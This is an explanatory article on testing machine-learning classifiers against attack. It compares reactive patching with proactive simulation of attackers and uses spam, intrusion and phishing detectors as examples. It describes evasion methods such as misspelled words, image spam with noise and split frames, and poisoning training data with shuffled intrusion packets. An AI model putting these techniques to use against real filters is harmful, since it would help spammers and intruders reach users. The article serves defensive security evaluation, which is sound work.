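# Anticipating or reacting to attacks on classifiers, and testing their security by simulated attack

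## Why does ordinary testing fail when someone is attacking the classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, network traffic into intrusions and normal use, or fingerprints into the account owner's and other people's. Most classifiers learn their rules from examples that people have labelled, a process called training. In security work, many of the items come from people who want the classifier to get them wrong. Spammers reword their messages, intruders alter their network packets, and impostors press copies of other people's fingerprints onto sensors. Adversarial machine learning studies these contests, and one of its central questions is whether designers should change a classifier after observing attacks (reactive defence) or anticipate and simulate attacks and change it before deployment (proactive defence). The question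 is pressing because standard tests do not show how well a classifier withstands attack.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A classifier works on features, which are measurable properties of an item. In a simple spam filter, each feature records whether a particular word occurs in the message. The filter adds up the weights of the words it finds, adds a constant (the bias), and compares the resulting score with a threshold. The simplest version of the support vector machine, a popular learning method in security applications, produces a rule of this form (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*).

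A toy spam filter has weights for five words (viagra +2.0, free +1.5, click +0.5, meeting −1.0 and regards −1.2) and a bias of −1.0. It labels a message legitimate if the score is below zero and spam otherwise. A message with the first three words scores 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.0 = 3.0, so the filter blocks it. Ten invented messages, reduced to the words that have weights, score as follows.

| Words in the message | True class | Score |
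|---|---|---|
| viagra, free, click | spam | 3.0 |
| viagra, free | spam | 2.5 |
| viagra, click | spam | 1.5 |
| free, click | spam | 1.0 |
| free, regards | spam | −0.7 |
| free | legitimate | 0.5 |
| free, meeting | legitimate | −0.5 |
| meeting | legitimate | −2.0 |
| regards | legitimate | −2.2 |
| meeting, regards | legitimate | −3.2 |

The true positive rate is the share of spam that the filter blocks, here four messages in five, or 0.8. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate mail that it blocks, here one message in five, or 0.2. Both rates depend on the threshold. If the designer raises it from 0 to 0.8, the filter still blocks four spam messages and no longer blocks any legitimate mail. Lowering it to −1.0 makes the filter block all five spam messages and two legitimate ones.

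The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. A perfect filter has an area of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The ten messages form 25 pairs of one spam and one legitimate message. The spam message scores higher in 23 of them, so the toy filter's area is 0.92.

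Designers rarely care equally about every part of the curve. Fawcett points out in *"In vivo" spam filtering* that missing a spam message is a slight irritation but losing a legitimate one can be critical, so a filter has to run where false positives are rare. He also notes that nobody knows exactly how much worse the second error is, and that this differs from one user to the next.

### What cross-validation estimates

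A designer wants to know these rates for mail that has not arrived yet. Testing on the training messages would make the filter look more accurate than it is, because its weights were fitted to those messages. K-fold cross-validation is a common remedy. The designer randomly divides the labelled messages into K equal groups, often ten, trains on all but one, and records the errors on the group left out. The designer repeats this until each group has been left out once, then averages all the errors to estimate future error.

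Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, state the conditions under which ordinary testing makes sense. The labelled examples are drawn independently from a probability distribution P, which determines how often each kind of message appears with each label. The aim is to estimate the expected error on a new example, also drawn from P.

They study how good the estimate is when those conditions hold, and find it worse than its popularity suggests. For ordinary linear regression, they prove that cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the particular model the designer will deploy. In one simulation with 90 examples and 1,000 features, confidence intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They propose nested cross-validation, which widens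 the intervals to roughly the right size. Corrections of this kind still rely on the assumption about P, because they draw every group of test messages from the same old mail.

### How an attacker breaks the assumption

Ordinary testing relies on what Biggio, Fumera and Roli call the stationarity assumption in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017, first published in a journal in 2014). The assumption has two parts. The first is that the proportions of the classes stay the same, so the share of spam in next month's mail equals the share in the training data. The second is that the contents of each class stay the same, so spam keeps using the same words. An attacker can violate the first by sending more spam and the second by wording it differently.

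Suppose the spammers work out that "viagra" and "free" raise their scores the most and start to write "v1agra" and "fr3e". Neither spelling is among the five features, so neither adds anything to the score. The five spam messages now score −0.5, −1.0, −0.5, −0.5 and −2.2, and the filter lets all of them through. Its true positive rate falls from 0.8 to 0. Its false positive rate stays at 0.2, because the legitimate senders have changed nothing, and the area under the curve falls from 0.92 to 0.60. Testing on more old mail would have given a more precise estimate of the filter's performance on that mail, but it would not have predicted this drop.

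Mail also changes when nobody is attacking a filter, which researchers call concept drift. Fawcett gives examples from 2002 and 2003. He combined one archive of spam with his own saved mail and estimated that the weekly share of spam ranged from about 0.67 to 0.99 within a single year. Words such as "nigeria" and "assistance" were weak signs of spam until the "Nigerian money" scam became common. In April 2003 sellers sent large amounts of spam advertising decks of playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon afterwards few of the words peculiar to that campaign still helped to predict spam.

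Fawcett treats the spammers' "arms race" with filters as a separate cause of drift. The distinction matters for testing because an attack replaces P with a distribution that depends on the filter. If the toy filter had put its weight on other words, the spammers would have respelled those instead. Ordinary drift would have happened whichever filter was running, just as the playing cards would have gone on sale anyway. It may hurt a filter, help it or make no difference, while attackers look for the changes that hurt. Retraining on recent mail deals with a new topic for as long as the topic lasts, but when spammers are responding to the filter, retraining changes it and gives them a reason to adapt again.

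Biggio and colleagues also explain that the purpose of testing differs: an evaluator concerned with drift wants to know how quickly a classifier recovers after a change, while one concerned with attackers tries to find the most relevant threats before deployment. Drift and attacks are hard to tell apart in a real inbox, where a designer looking at a missed message often cannot know whether the sender chose odd words to get past the filter or had an odd product to sell.

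### The reactive cycle

Security designers have mostly dealt with this by responding to each attack as it comes. In the account that Biggio and colleagues give in their work on support vector machines, the contest runs in a loop:

1. The attacker studies the filter, for instance to learn which words it penalises.
2. The attacker sends altered messages, with "che4p" in place of "cheap".
3. The designer collects and studies the messages that got through.
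4. The designer updates the filter, usually by retraining it or adding features, so that "che4p" now counts as a sign of spam too.

After the filter is retrained, the attacker studies the new version. In the toy example, retraining might give "v1agra" and "fr3e" the old weights of +2.0 and +1.5. The first message would then score 3.0 again until the spammers found another spelling.

Spammers and filter makers went through this cycle several times with image spam in 2006. Graham-Cumming (2006), who kept a public catalogue of spammers' tricks, reports in *The rise and rise of image-based spam* that text filters had by then become good at recognizing misspelled words. Spammers responded by putting the whole message into a picture. The toy filter would give such a message a score of −1.0, its bias alone, whatever the message advertised. Graham-Cumming cites figures from IronPort, an email security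 firm, that put the share of images in all spam at 1% in June 2005 and 16% a year later. A company statement in Out-Law's *Spam volumes rocket as images bypass filters says security firm* puts the later share at "more than 12%" and says that 78% of these messages passed through first- and second-generation filters. The 78% figure deserves some caution because the firm had newer filters to sell.

The best record of the individual moves concerns SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter. The new messages, mostly stock scams and pharmacy adverts, avoided its existing image rules so well that Edge (2006), in *Fighting image spam*, inferred that spammers were testing drafts on it first. The developers found that words in the images were misspelled, as they had long been in text spam. They released a plug-in that used optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the images to text, then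 looked for approximate matches with a list of suspect words. A second plug-in did not read the text but raised the spam score of messages whose images covered more than about 180,000 pixels.

Edge's article, dated 23 August 2006, reports that spammers had begun to scatter faint random "snow" behind the text. Human readers barely noticed it, but it spoiled the OCR output, so the developers had added a step that removed small specks before the scan. By November Graham-Cumming could describe several more tricks. Some spammers cut a picture into random rectangles that the formatting of the email reassembled on screen. Others sent animations that showed frames of noise for milliseconds before and after one frame with the real message, which a filter could find by picking the frame displayed longest. The most elaborate version split the pixels of the text between two frames, so that neither was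 legible alone. The plug-in's developers reported that their latest release merged the frames and read the result.

Attackers could obscure their images only so much. Some spammers tried fonts that OCR could not make out, but recipients could hardly read them either, and the tactic died away. The developer who invented the OCR plug-in wrote in a comment under Edge's article that a spam image is still an advertisement, and the more its sender obscures it, the less it appeals. The developer still expected spammers to get around the plug-in eventually. The team was trying to keep the plug-in's internals secret, but the developer did not think that would work forever.

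Filter designers could have anticipated image spam. Graham-Cumming's catalogue had opened with it in January 2003, and SpamAssassin users had been discussing OCR since 2002, yet the OCR plug-ins arrived only in 2006. Waiting may have been reasonable while images made up 1% of spam, but it meant that the defence came after image spam had surged. The designers also had little idea how well their defences worked. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) brought the problem into the research literature with a method for analysing the text inside the pictures. A year later, Virus Bulletin's *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (2007) still reported that it was unclear how effectively obscured images evaded OCR-based filters, and that guidelines for building such filters were therefore lacking.

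Image spam later declined, but Biggio, Corona and their co-authors call the cause debatable. Filters may have helped, but images also took spammers more time to generate and more bandwidth to send than plain text. Spammers and filter designers are still adapting to each other. *VBSF* (2025) deals with "hidden salting", formatting tricks that make an email's source differ from what its reader sees, and proposes a filter that renders each email as an image and runs OCR on it.

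The image spammers used only evasion, which means changing an input at the time of use so that the classifier gets it wrong. One measure of attack strength is how far the attacker can change the input. Poisoning means inserting or changing training data so that the classifier learns something wrong. The fourth step of the cycle makes poisoning possible, because a designer who retrains on newly collected mail is training partly on messages that the attacker wrote. A spammer could add the word "meeting" to spam until retraining moved the word's weight from −1.0 to 0. The legitimate message containing "free" and "meeting" would then score 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the filter would block it.

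## What is the case for anticipating attacks instead of patching after them?

In the reactive cycle, a designer learns of each new trick from messages that have already reached users. Anticipating attacks is meant to avoid this delay, and the case for it rests on four premises. First, attackers will try to fool the classifier because they profit from doing so. Second, designers can predict at least part of what attackers will do. Third, finding a weakness before deployment costs less than finding it afterwards. Fourth, each weakness that a designer closes in advance makes the next one harder to find, which slows the cycle.

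*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) lists arms races in several areas besides spam. Fraudsters drop the habits that gave them away, merchants redesign their websites to confuse price-comparison programs, and webmasters rearrange pages and links to climb the search rankings until the search engines change their rules. Designers were rebuilding their classifiers by hand after each round of attacks. Dalvi and colleagues wanted to automate part of that work by calculating the attacker's best move and preparing the classifier for it.

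### A spam filter that plans one move ahead

"Adversarial Classification" (Dalvi et al., 2004) treats spam filtering as a game between a filter designer and a spammer. In its experiments, the designer gains 1 point for each correctly sorted message, loses 1 for letting a spam message through, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through but loses points for every change made to it, so disguising a message is worthwhile only if the changes lose fewer than 20 points. The penalty reflects the fact that a spam message edited too heavily no longer sells anything.

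The designer starts with naive Bayes, which was then the usual method for spam filters. It estimates from training mail how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, and multiplies these ratios as if words occurred independently. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the result is a score much like the toy filter's. The threshold depends on the penalties for errors. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 10, the filter should block a message only when it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as to be legitimate. If the penalty is 100, the message must be more than 50.5 times as likely to be spam.

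The spammer knows the filter and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that gets a message past it, which Dalvi and colleagues call the minimum cost camouflage. Suppose that a spammer can only add words to get past the toy filter, at a cost of 1 each. The message "free, click" scores 1.0. Adding "meeting" brings it to 0, which is not low enough, but adding "regards" instead brings it to −0.2, and the filter lets it through. "Viagra, free, click" scores 3.0, and adding both words only brings it to 0.8, so the spammer leaves it unchanged.

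The designer now works out what the spammer will do and adjusts the filter. For each incoming message x′, the designer estimates how often spammers would send it after disguising their mail:

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would send as x′.

The sum includes x′ itself if the spammer would send it unchanged. Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, that 20% of spam reads "free, click", and that "free, click, regards" makes up 0.1% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail. On old mail the odds that "free, click, regards" is spam are 0.1 to 1, so the filter passes it. Once spammers add "regards" to all their "free, click" messages, it makes up 20.1% of spam and the odds rise to 20.1 to 1. The adjusted filter blocks it if wrongly blocking a message is 10 times as bad as passing spam, and passes it if wrongly blocking is 100 times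 as bad. When the filter blocks it, the 1% of legitimate mail with those three words is blocked too. The spammer can still get through by adding both "meeting" and "regards", but that means adding two words instead of one, a small example of how anticipation is supposed to make attackers work harder.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the method on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They simulated three attacks, in which spammers could add up to 20 words, add words totaling up to 200 characters, or replace up to 20 words with synonyms. The table shows how many of the 481 spam messages got through.

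| Simulated spammer | Filter | Blocking legitimate mail costs 10 | Costs 100 | Costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | standard | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Adds words | standard | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adds words | adjusted | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Adds characters | standard | 477 | 477 | 477 |
| Adds characters | adjusted | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Uses synonyms | standard | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Uses synonyms | adjusted | 164 | 196 | 229 |

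Neither filter blocked more than two legitimate messages. Adding words to spam defeated the standard filter completely. The adjusted filter did as well under that attack as the standard filter had done with no attack. Synonyms hurt the adjusted filter more than added words did, but it still stopped most of the spam in every case.

These results describe a spammer who does exactly what the designer predicted. If the designer assumes that spammers always disguise "free, click", the adjusted filter classifies a message that reads "free, click" as legitimate, even when a spammer sent it. In the word-adding test with a cost of 10, the standard filter blocked 387 spam messages before any attack, and the spammer could disguise all of them. The equations imply that the adjusted filter would have passed all 387 if the spammer had sent them unaltered. Dalvi and colleagues observed that the same effect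 also stops the filter from blocking legitimate messages that resemble undisguised spam. A cautious designer could block whatever either filter blocks, and accept the false positives of both.

The spammer in this game also knows every weight in the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and instead studied how an attacker could reverse-engineer a classifier.

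### From one game to a design cycle

Dalvi and colleagues predicted one kind of attack on one kind of classifier. To prepare classifiers in general, a designer needs a way to list possible attacks. In 2010 Barreno, Nelson and colleagues published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and examined how each class affects the costs of attacker and defender. It classifies attacks by whether they are poisoning or evasion, whether they aim to get bad items in or keep good items out, and whether they concern a few particular items or any items at all. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, also gives a taxonomy and discusses the features of each application that limit what an attacker can do.

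Designers can use lists like these to find attacks they might not otherwise consider. Image spam, misspellings and added words are all evasion, meant to get spam past the filter. An attacker could instead use poisoning to make the filter block legitimate mail. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source filter, useless in this way. They also showed how to stop a victim from receiving one specific email, and proposed two defences.

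Biggio and colleagues turned the idea into a cycle that mirrors the reactive one, except that the designer plays both parts:

1. The designer describes a possible attacker.
2. The designer simulates the attack that such a person would make.
3. The designer measures how much damage it does to the classifier.
4. The designer develops a countermeasure if the damage calls for one, and starts again.

Biggio and colleagues expect that anticipating attacks before deployment will delay every step of the real arms race, because attackers will need more time, skill and resources to find a remaining weakness. The system should then stay secure for longer with less human supervision. Biggio and Roli later condensed the advice into three rules: know your adversary, be proactive, and protect yourself.

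The expected delay is inferred from how much effort attacks take. Testing it directly would require two comparable systems in the field, one prepared for attacks and one not, and a record of how long each held out. The inference is sound where the remaining attacks really do take more effort. But in the toy example, the second disguise took two words instead of one, which would hardly deter a spammer who gains 20 per message.

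### Security by design and Kerckhoffs's principle

A designer could also try to slow attackers by hiding how the classifier works, as the developers of SpamAssassin's OCR plug-in did. Engineers call this security by obscurity. The opposite policy, security by design, is to build a system that stays secure even if attackers learn how it works. The cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this policy in its classic form in 1883, writing that a military cipher must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, which the users can easily change, has to stay secret.

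A classifier has nothing that corresponds neatly to a cryptographic key. Its weights don't work like one because they come from data, and a designer who retrains on similar mail will get similar weights. A spammer can collect mail, train a similar filter, and learn roughly which words count against a message. Biggio and colleagues therefore advise designers to make only minimal and realistic assumptions about what attackers will never find out. Testing a filter against a spammer who knows every weight, as Dalvi and colleagues did, applies Kerckhoffs's principle at its strictest. Such a test shows how the filter would do if all its secrets leaked, which may be far worse than how it does while some of them hold.

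### How many moves ahead?

If the designer can plan for the spammer's next move, the spammer can plan for that, and so on. In game theory, this regress can end at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues proved that an equilibrium always exists when every change to a message either is impossible or reduces the spammer's payoff by the same fixed amount. But to find it, the players would have to know the exact probability of every possible message.

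The calculation is infeasible in general. The toy filter's five words allow 2⁵ = 32 possible messages. A filter labels each one as spam or legitimate, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible filters. With ten words, the number of possible filters has 309 digits. An equilibrium strategy also assumes that the opponent plays perfectly, and the theory does not cover how to play against one who doesn't.

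Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides take turns in a simulation, with the spammer adding words and always treating the current filter as naive Bayes. The adjusted filter beat the plain one in every round, but the designer's results never settled and alternated between two levels. The spammer first added the words that looked most innocent. Once the filter had learned from that mail, those words no longer looked innocent, so the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam and came to look innocent again, so the spammer went back to them in the next round.

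A designer who noticed the alternation could treat both sets of words as suspicious, preparing for a range of attacks instead of predicting the next one. Biggio and colleagues recommend something similar. They hold that nobody can predict which kinds of attack a classifier will face or how many of each, so they propose a what-if analysis in which the designer chooses several plausible attackers and measures what each could do. Considering several possible next moves requires fewer assumptions than predicting a single sequence of five, because the designer does not have to guess what the spammer believes about the designer.

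### The price of attacks that never come

A designer who prepares for several attacks will build some defences that nobody ever tests. Let c be the cost of building a defence in advance, including the legitimate mail it blocks, p the probability that the attack comes, L the damage it does before the designer reacts, and r the cost of the patch. Building the defence in advance is worthwhile when c < p(L + r). If c = 10, L = 30 and r = 10, the attack has to be more than 25% likely. If the designer can think of twenty such attacks and only one will happen, defending against all of them costs 200, while waiting and patching costs 40.

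Waiting looks worse as L grows. For example, no patch undoes the damage when an intruder copies a company's files. Waiting also looks worse if the designer can tell which attacks are likely, since p then rises for a few attacks and falls for the rest. Under certain conditions, though, a defender who learns well from past attacks can provably do nearly as well as one who plans ahead.

For machine learning, c can be large. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, point out that current methods of making models robust are expensive and make the models less accurate on ordinary inputs. They argue that changing another part of the system's design may remove the risk without that sacrifice. For instance, a bank worried about fake faces could also ask for a password.

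The cycle that Biggio and colleagues propose weakens the objection, because it separates looking for a weakness from fixing it. A designer who has simulated an attack and found it damaging but unlikely can write down the countermeasure and wait to deploy it until the first signs of the attack. SpamAssassin's developers could have treated OCR this way. Testing a prototype on obscured images in 2005 would have taken some resources, but fewer than running OCR on everyone's mail while images were still rare in spam.

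### What real attackers do

The case for anticipating attacks assumes that designers can imagine attackers who resemble the real ones. Researchers who study evasion often assume an attacker who computes gradients. A gradient lists how much a slight change in each feature would change the classifier's score, so the attacker can use it to decide which changes to make first. For the toy filter, the gradient is the list of weights.

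In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for attackers who use gradients. The team, from universities and companies including Meta and Norton, began the work after a July 2022 seminar where participants from industry kept remarking that real attackers guess. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved gradients.

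Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning (neural networks with many layers). Phishing pages imitate a trusted website to steal passwords and other data. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training data. When the researchers examined a small subset of the others, they found simple tricks that have been known for decades, including blurred logos and added background patterns. They attribute most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes that its developers could not have predicted, so drift did more harm here than deliberate attack.

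The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss an attacker skilled enough to get a page confidently classified as harmless. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that gradient attacks never happen, and they call for forensic methods that could detect them.

Their other two cases concern costs. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones, which need not use machine learning, stop large-scale attacks, such as attempts to probe the system with many queries. Deep learning is used mostly at the bottom, where few events arrive. The system also delays its response, so spammers may not know which action gave them away, or that a classifier was involved at all. This secrecy would violate Kerckhoffs's principle, but it still makes attacks harder.

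The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams altered phishing pages to evade a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit. The team in third place needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually compare attacks by number of queries, which would favor the slower attack here, although a criminal might prefer the faster one. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and reviewed the 88 on adversarial machine learning. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

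A phishing page that evades a detector must still fool a person. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested how well 470 participants could recognise such pages. Half judged legitimate pages mixed with ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages mixed with phishing pages that had evaded a detector, some made in the laboratory and some drawn from the real pages that Apruzzese and colleagues had collected. Participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. This fits the premise that a good detector puts attackers at a disadvantage, here by leading them to send out less convincing pages. The comparison is rough, because the real evasive pages covered eight brands and the ordinary ones fifteen, and because participants knew they were looking for phishing.

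The results for the laboratory pages are less reassuring. Yuan and colleagues tried adding images at the foot of the page, introducing typing errors, making the password visible and changing the background. Only the typing errors made a page noticeably easier for people to spot. The other three changes therefore gave attackers easy ways to fool both the detector and the victim, and a designer could have found them by simulating attacks, without computing a gradient.

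Later work on network intrusion detection reaches similar conclusions, mostly by argument. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that an attack is even harder when the model keeps changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) lists three obstacles: outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed detector, the detector is not built to answer their queries, and they cannot alter the features of network traffic freely because those features depend on one another. It describes the practical attacks as simple changes made blindly, and most defences against gradient attacks as burdensome for little benefit. Both works cite Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases, so they give reasons to expect few gradient attacks but no new count of them.

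An attacker who lacks gradients may still find the same weaknesses by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses an attack that shortlists changes by gradient and then tries them out. The paper argues that real attackers could instead pick changes at random and keep the best, so the gradient only speeds up the search. This is an assumption about what attackers could do, and it requires that they have some way to try changes out. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* studies image classifiers that companies offer as cloud services, where attackers can send queries but cannot see the model. Researchers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacks worked less well against real cloud services, and the paper attributes the gap to common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

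## How is an attacker simulated before a classifier is deployed?

A designer who wants to test a filter against attack first has to decide what kind of attacker to imitate. A spammer who knows every weight in the filter and can alter five words per message will do more damage than one who changes a single word by guesswork. Researchers used to make these choices for one application, one classifier and one attack at a time, so designers in other fields could not easily reuse their methods. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, by Biggio and colleagues, proposed a general framework. The designer describes an attack scenario, translates it into a probability model, uses the model to build training and test sets, and measures how the classifier performs on them.

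### The adversary model

The scenario starts from an adversary model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Biggio and colleagues assume that the attacker acts rationally, so the best attack follows once the designer has fixed all three.

The attacker's goal is a quantity to maximise or minimise. Most of the options come from the taxonomy of Barreno and colleagues. The attacker may want to get bad items in (an integrity violation) or keep good items out (an availability violation), for particular items or for any. The attacker may also want to extract confidential information from the classifier (a privacy violation). An ordinary spammer wants to maximise the share of all spam that gets through. A thief reconstructing one person's fingerprint from a scanner's responses might want to use as few queries as possible. For classifiers with more than two classes, *Wild Patterns*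 (Biggio and Roli, 2017) adds that the attacker may want one specific wrong answer or accept any wrong answer.

The attacker's knowledge has five parts, which for the toy spam filter would be:

1. the training data, meaning the labelled messages;
2. the features, meaning the five words;
3. the learning algorithm and the kind of rule it produces, here a weighted sum;
4. the rule's parameters, meaning the weights, the bias and the threshold;
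5. feedback from the filter, such as whether a trial message got through.

The designer also defines the attacker's capability. This includes whether the attacker can alter the training data, the items that the classifier sorts in use, or both, and whether the attack changes the proportions of the classes. The designer then sets how many items of each class the attacker controls, which features the attacker can change, and by how much. The limits on changing features depend heavily on the application. A spammer can respell one word and leave the rest alone, but some features of network traffic change together, and a virus writer has to keep the program working.

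From these assumptions, the designer derives the attack strategy, which specifies the new class proportions, the fraction of each class that the attacker alters, and how the features of the altered items change. In the spam example that Biggio and colleagues work through, the attacker knows the filter's weights and threshold, controls all the spam and none of the legitimate mail, and can insert or misspell up to n_max words per message. The best attack on a message x is then

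A(x) = the x′ that minimises Σ wᵢx′ᵢ, subject to Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max.

Here wᵢ is the weight of word i, and xᵢ is 1 if the word occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. The second sum counts the changed words. The solution is to take the words in order of absolute weight, largest first, misspelling those in the message that raise the score and adding missing ones that lower it, until the budget runs out. In the toy filter, the message "viagra, free, click" scores 3.0. With a budget of one word, the spammer misspells "viagra" and the score falls to 1.0, which is still spam. With a budget of two, the spammer also misspells "free", and the message gets through at −0.5.

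This spammer differs from the one Dalvi and colleagues imagined, who made the smallest change that would get a message through. In their work on support vector machines, Biggio and colleagues prefer an attacker who pushes the score as low as possible, because a designer can stop one who barely crosses the threshold by moving it slightly. For example, the message "free, click" scores 1.0. Adding "regards" lowers the score to −0.2, and a designer who lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.3 would catch the message without blocking any more of the legitimate mail in the table. Misspelling "free" lowers the score to −0.5. To catch that message, the designer would have to lower the threshold to −0.5, which would also block the legitimate message "free, meeting".

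### The data model

Ordinary testing treats each item as a draw from one distribution over features X and classes Y. Biggio and colleagues add a third variable, A, which is true if the attacker manipulated the item and false otherwise:

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A | Y) p(X | Y, A).

The three factors match the three parts of the attack strategy. The first gives the class proportions, the second gives the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and the third gives the features of manipulated and untouched items in each class. The designer writes one version of the model for the training data and one for the test data, because an attacker may be able to reach only one.

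The framework keeps the stationarity assumption for the untouched items, which follow the same distribution as the data the designer collected. Only the manipulated items get a new distribution, so the features of each class become a mixture:

p(X | Y) = p(X | Y, A = true) p(A = true | Y) + p(X | Y, A = false) p(A = false | Y).

Suppose the attacker can change one word in each message. The toy filter then blocks two of the five spam messages, down from four. If only half of all spam comes from senders who do this, the filter's true positive rate is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

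The same equation covers both evasion and poisoning attacks. To simulate evasion, the designer leaves the training data unchanged and marks every malicious test item as manipulated. To simulate poisoning, the designer adds manipulated items to the training data and leaves the test data unchanged. The table shows how Biggio and colleagues configured the model for their spam filter and for a network intrusion detector.

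| Setting | Evading the spam filter | Poisoning the intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious share of the training data | as collected | set by the attacker, up to a maximum |
| Manipulated share of malicious training items | none | all |
| Malicious share of the test data | as collected | as collected |
| Manipulated share of malicious test items | all | none |
| Manipulated share of legitimate items | none | none |

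A third example, in which impostors submit fake faces or fingerprints, uses the same settings as the spam filter. A designer could also give each kind of manipulation its own variable, to simulate one attacker who fakes a face and another who fakes a fingerprint. The designer could include ordinary drift in the same test by letting the distribution of items the attacker doesn't manipulate change over time.

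### Building the sets

The designer begins with one or more pairs of training and test sets, made in the usual way, for instance by cross-validation. If the attack does not touch a set, the designer uses it unchanged. Otherwise the designer builds a new set of the desired size by repeating three steps:

1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a from p(A | Y = y), to decide whether the item is manipulated.
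3. Draw the features x from p(X | Y = y, A = a), and add the item to the set with its class.

Designers rarely have a formula for the features of an email or a network packet. Instead, they can keep separate pools of manipulated and untouched examples for each class, and draw at random with replacement from the right pool. The two untouched pools come from the collected data. The designer creates the manipulated pools with whatever attack suits the application, such as the word-changing attack above.

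The intrusion detector shows how this works for poisoning. It learns what normal traffic to a web server looks like and raises an alarm when a packet looks unusual. Its features are the frequencies of the 256 possible byte values in a packet's contents. The detector retrains on recent traffic, so an attacker can try to make it treat intrusions as normal. The attacker shuffles the bytes of a packet from a planned intrusion. This keeps the frequencies the same but makes the packet harmless, so nobody has a reason to remove it from the training data.

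Biggio and colleagues used 20,000 legitimate packets from the first day of a recording as untouched training data. To make attack packets a share s of the training set, the designer adds 20,000 × s / (1 − s) of them. A 20% share therefore takes 5,000 attack packets, for a total of 25,000. Biggio and colleagues stopped at 50%, or 20,000 attack packets, because they thought it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

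The sampling steps produce 5,000 attack packets on average. Each of the 25,000 draws has a 20% chance of producing one, so the actual number will typically be within about 60 of that. The steps also draw the legitimate packets with replacement, so some of the original 20,000 will appear twice and others not at all. A designer who wants exact numbers could add 5,000 packets drawn from the attack pool to the original set.

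A larger simplification is that Biggio and colleagues took the features of both the poisoned training data and the test intrusions from the same 205 malicious packets, the only ones that came with the recording. A set with 5,000 attack packets therefore contains each one about 24 times. This is reasonable if the attacker has already chosen the intrusion and is preparing the detector for it, but it would overestimate the attack's effect if the later intrusions differed from the packets used as poison.

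Some poisoning attacks must be simulated in a different order because the best next attack item depends on what is already in the training data. The designer first draws all the classes and manipulation values, then fills in the untouched items, and finally adds the attack items one at a time, calculating each from the current training set.

Finally, designers train the classifier on the new training set, test it on the new test set, and average the results if there are several pairs. They can repeat the procedure with a stronger attacker each time. The results may change which classifier they choose. In the spam example, eight filters did about equally well on untouched mail but differed widely under attack. Biggio and colleagues expect the estimates to have about the same statistical errors as ordinary cross-validation. The overly narrow confidence intervals that Bates and colleagues found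 in cross-validation would presumably occur here too.

### How much should the attacker know?

What the attacker is assumed to know can change the outcome of a test as much as the number of words the attacker may alter. Biggio and Roli distinguish perfect knowledge, two versions of limited knowledge, and zero knowledge, according to which parts of the classifier the attacker has and which must be replaced with a substitute, or surrogate.

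| Part of the classifier | Perfect knowledge | Limited, with surrogate data | Limited, with surrogate learner | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | known | substitute | substitute | substitute |
| Features | known | known | known | partly guessed |
| Learning algorithm | known | known | substitute | substitute |
| Parameters | known | estimated | estimated | estimated |

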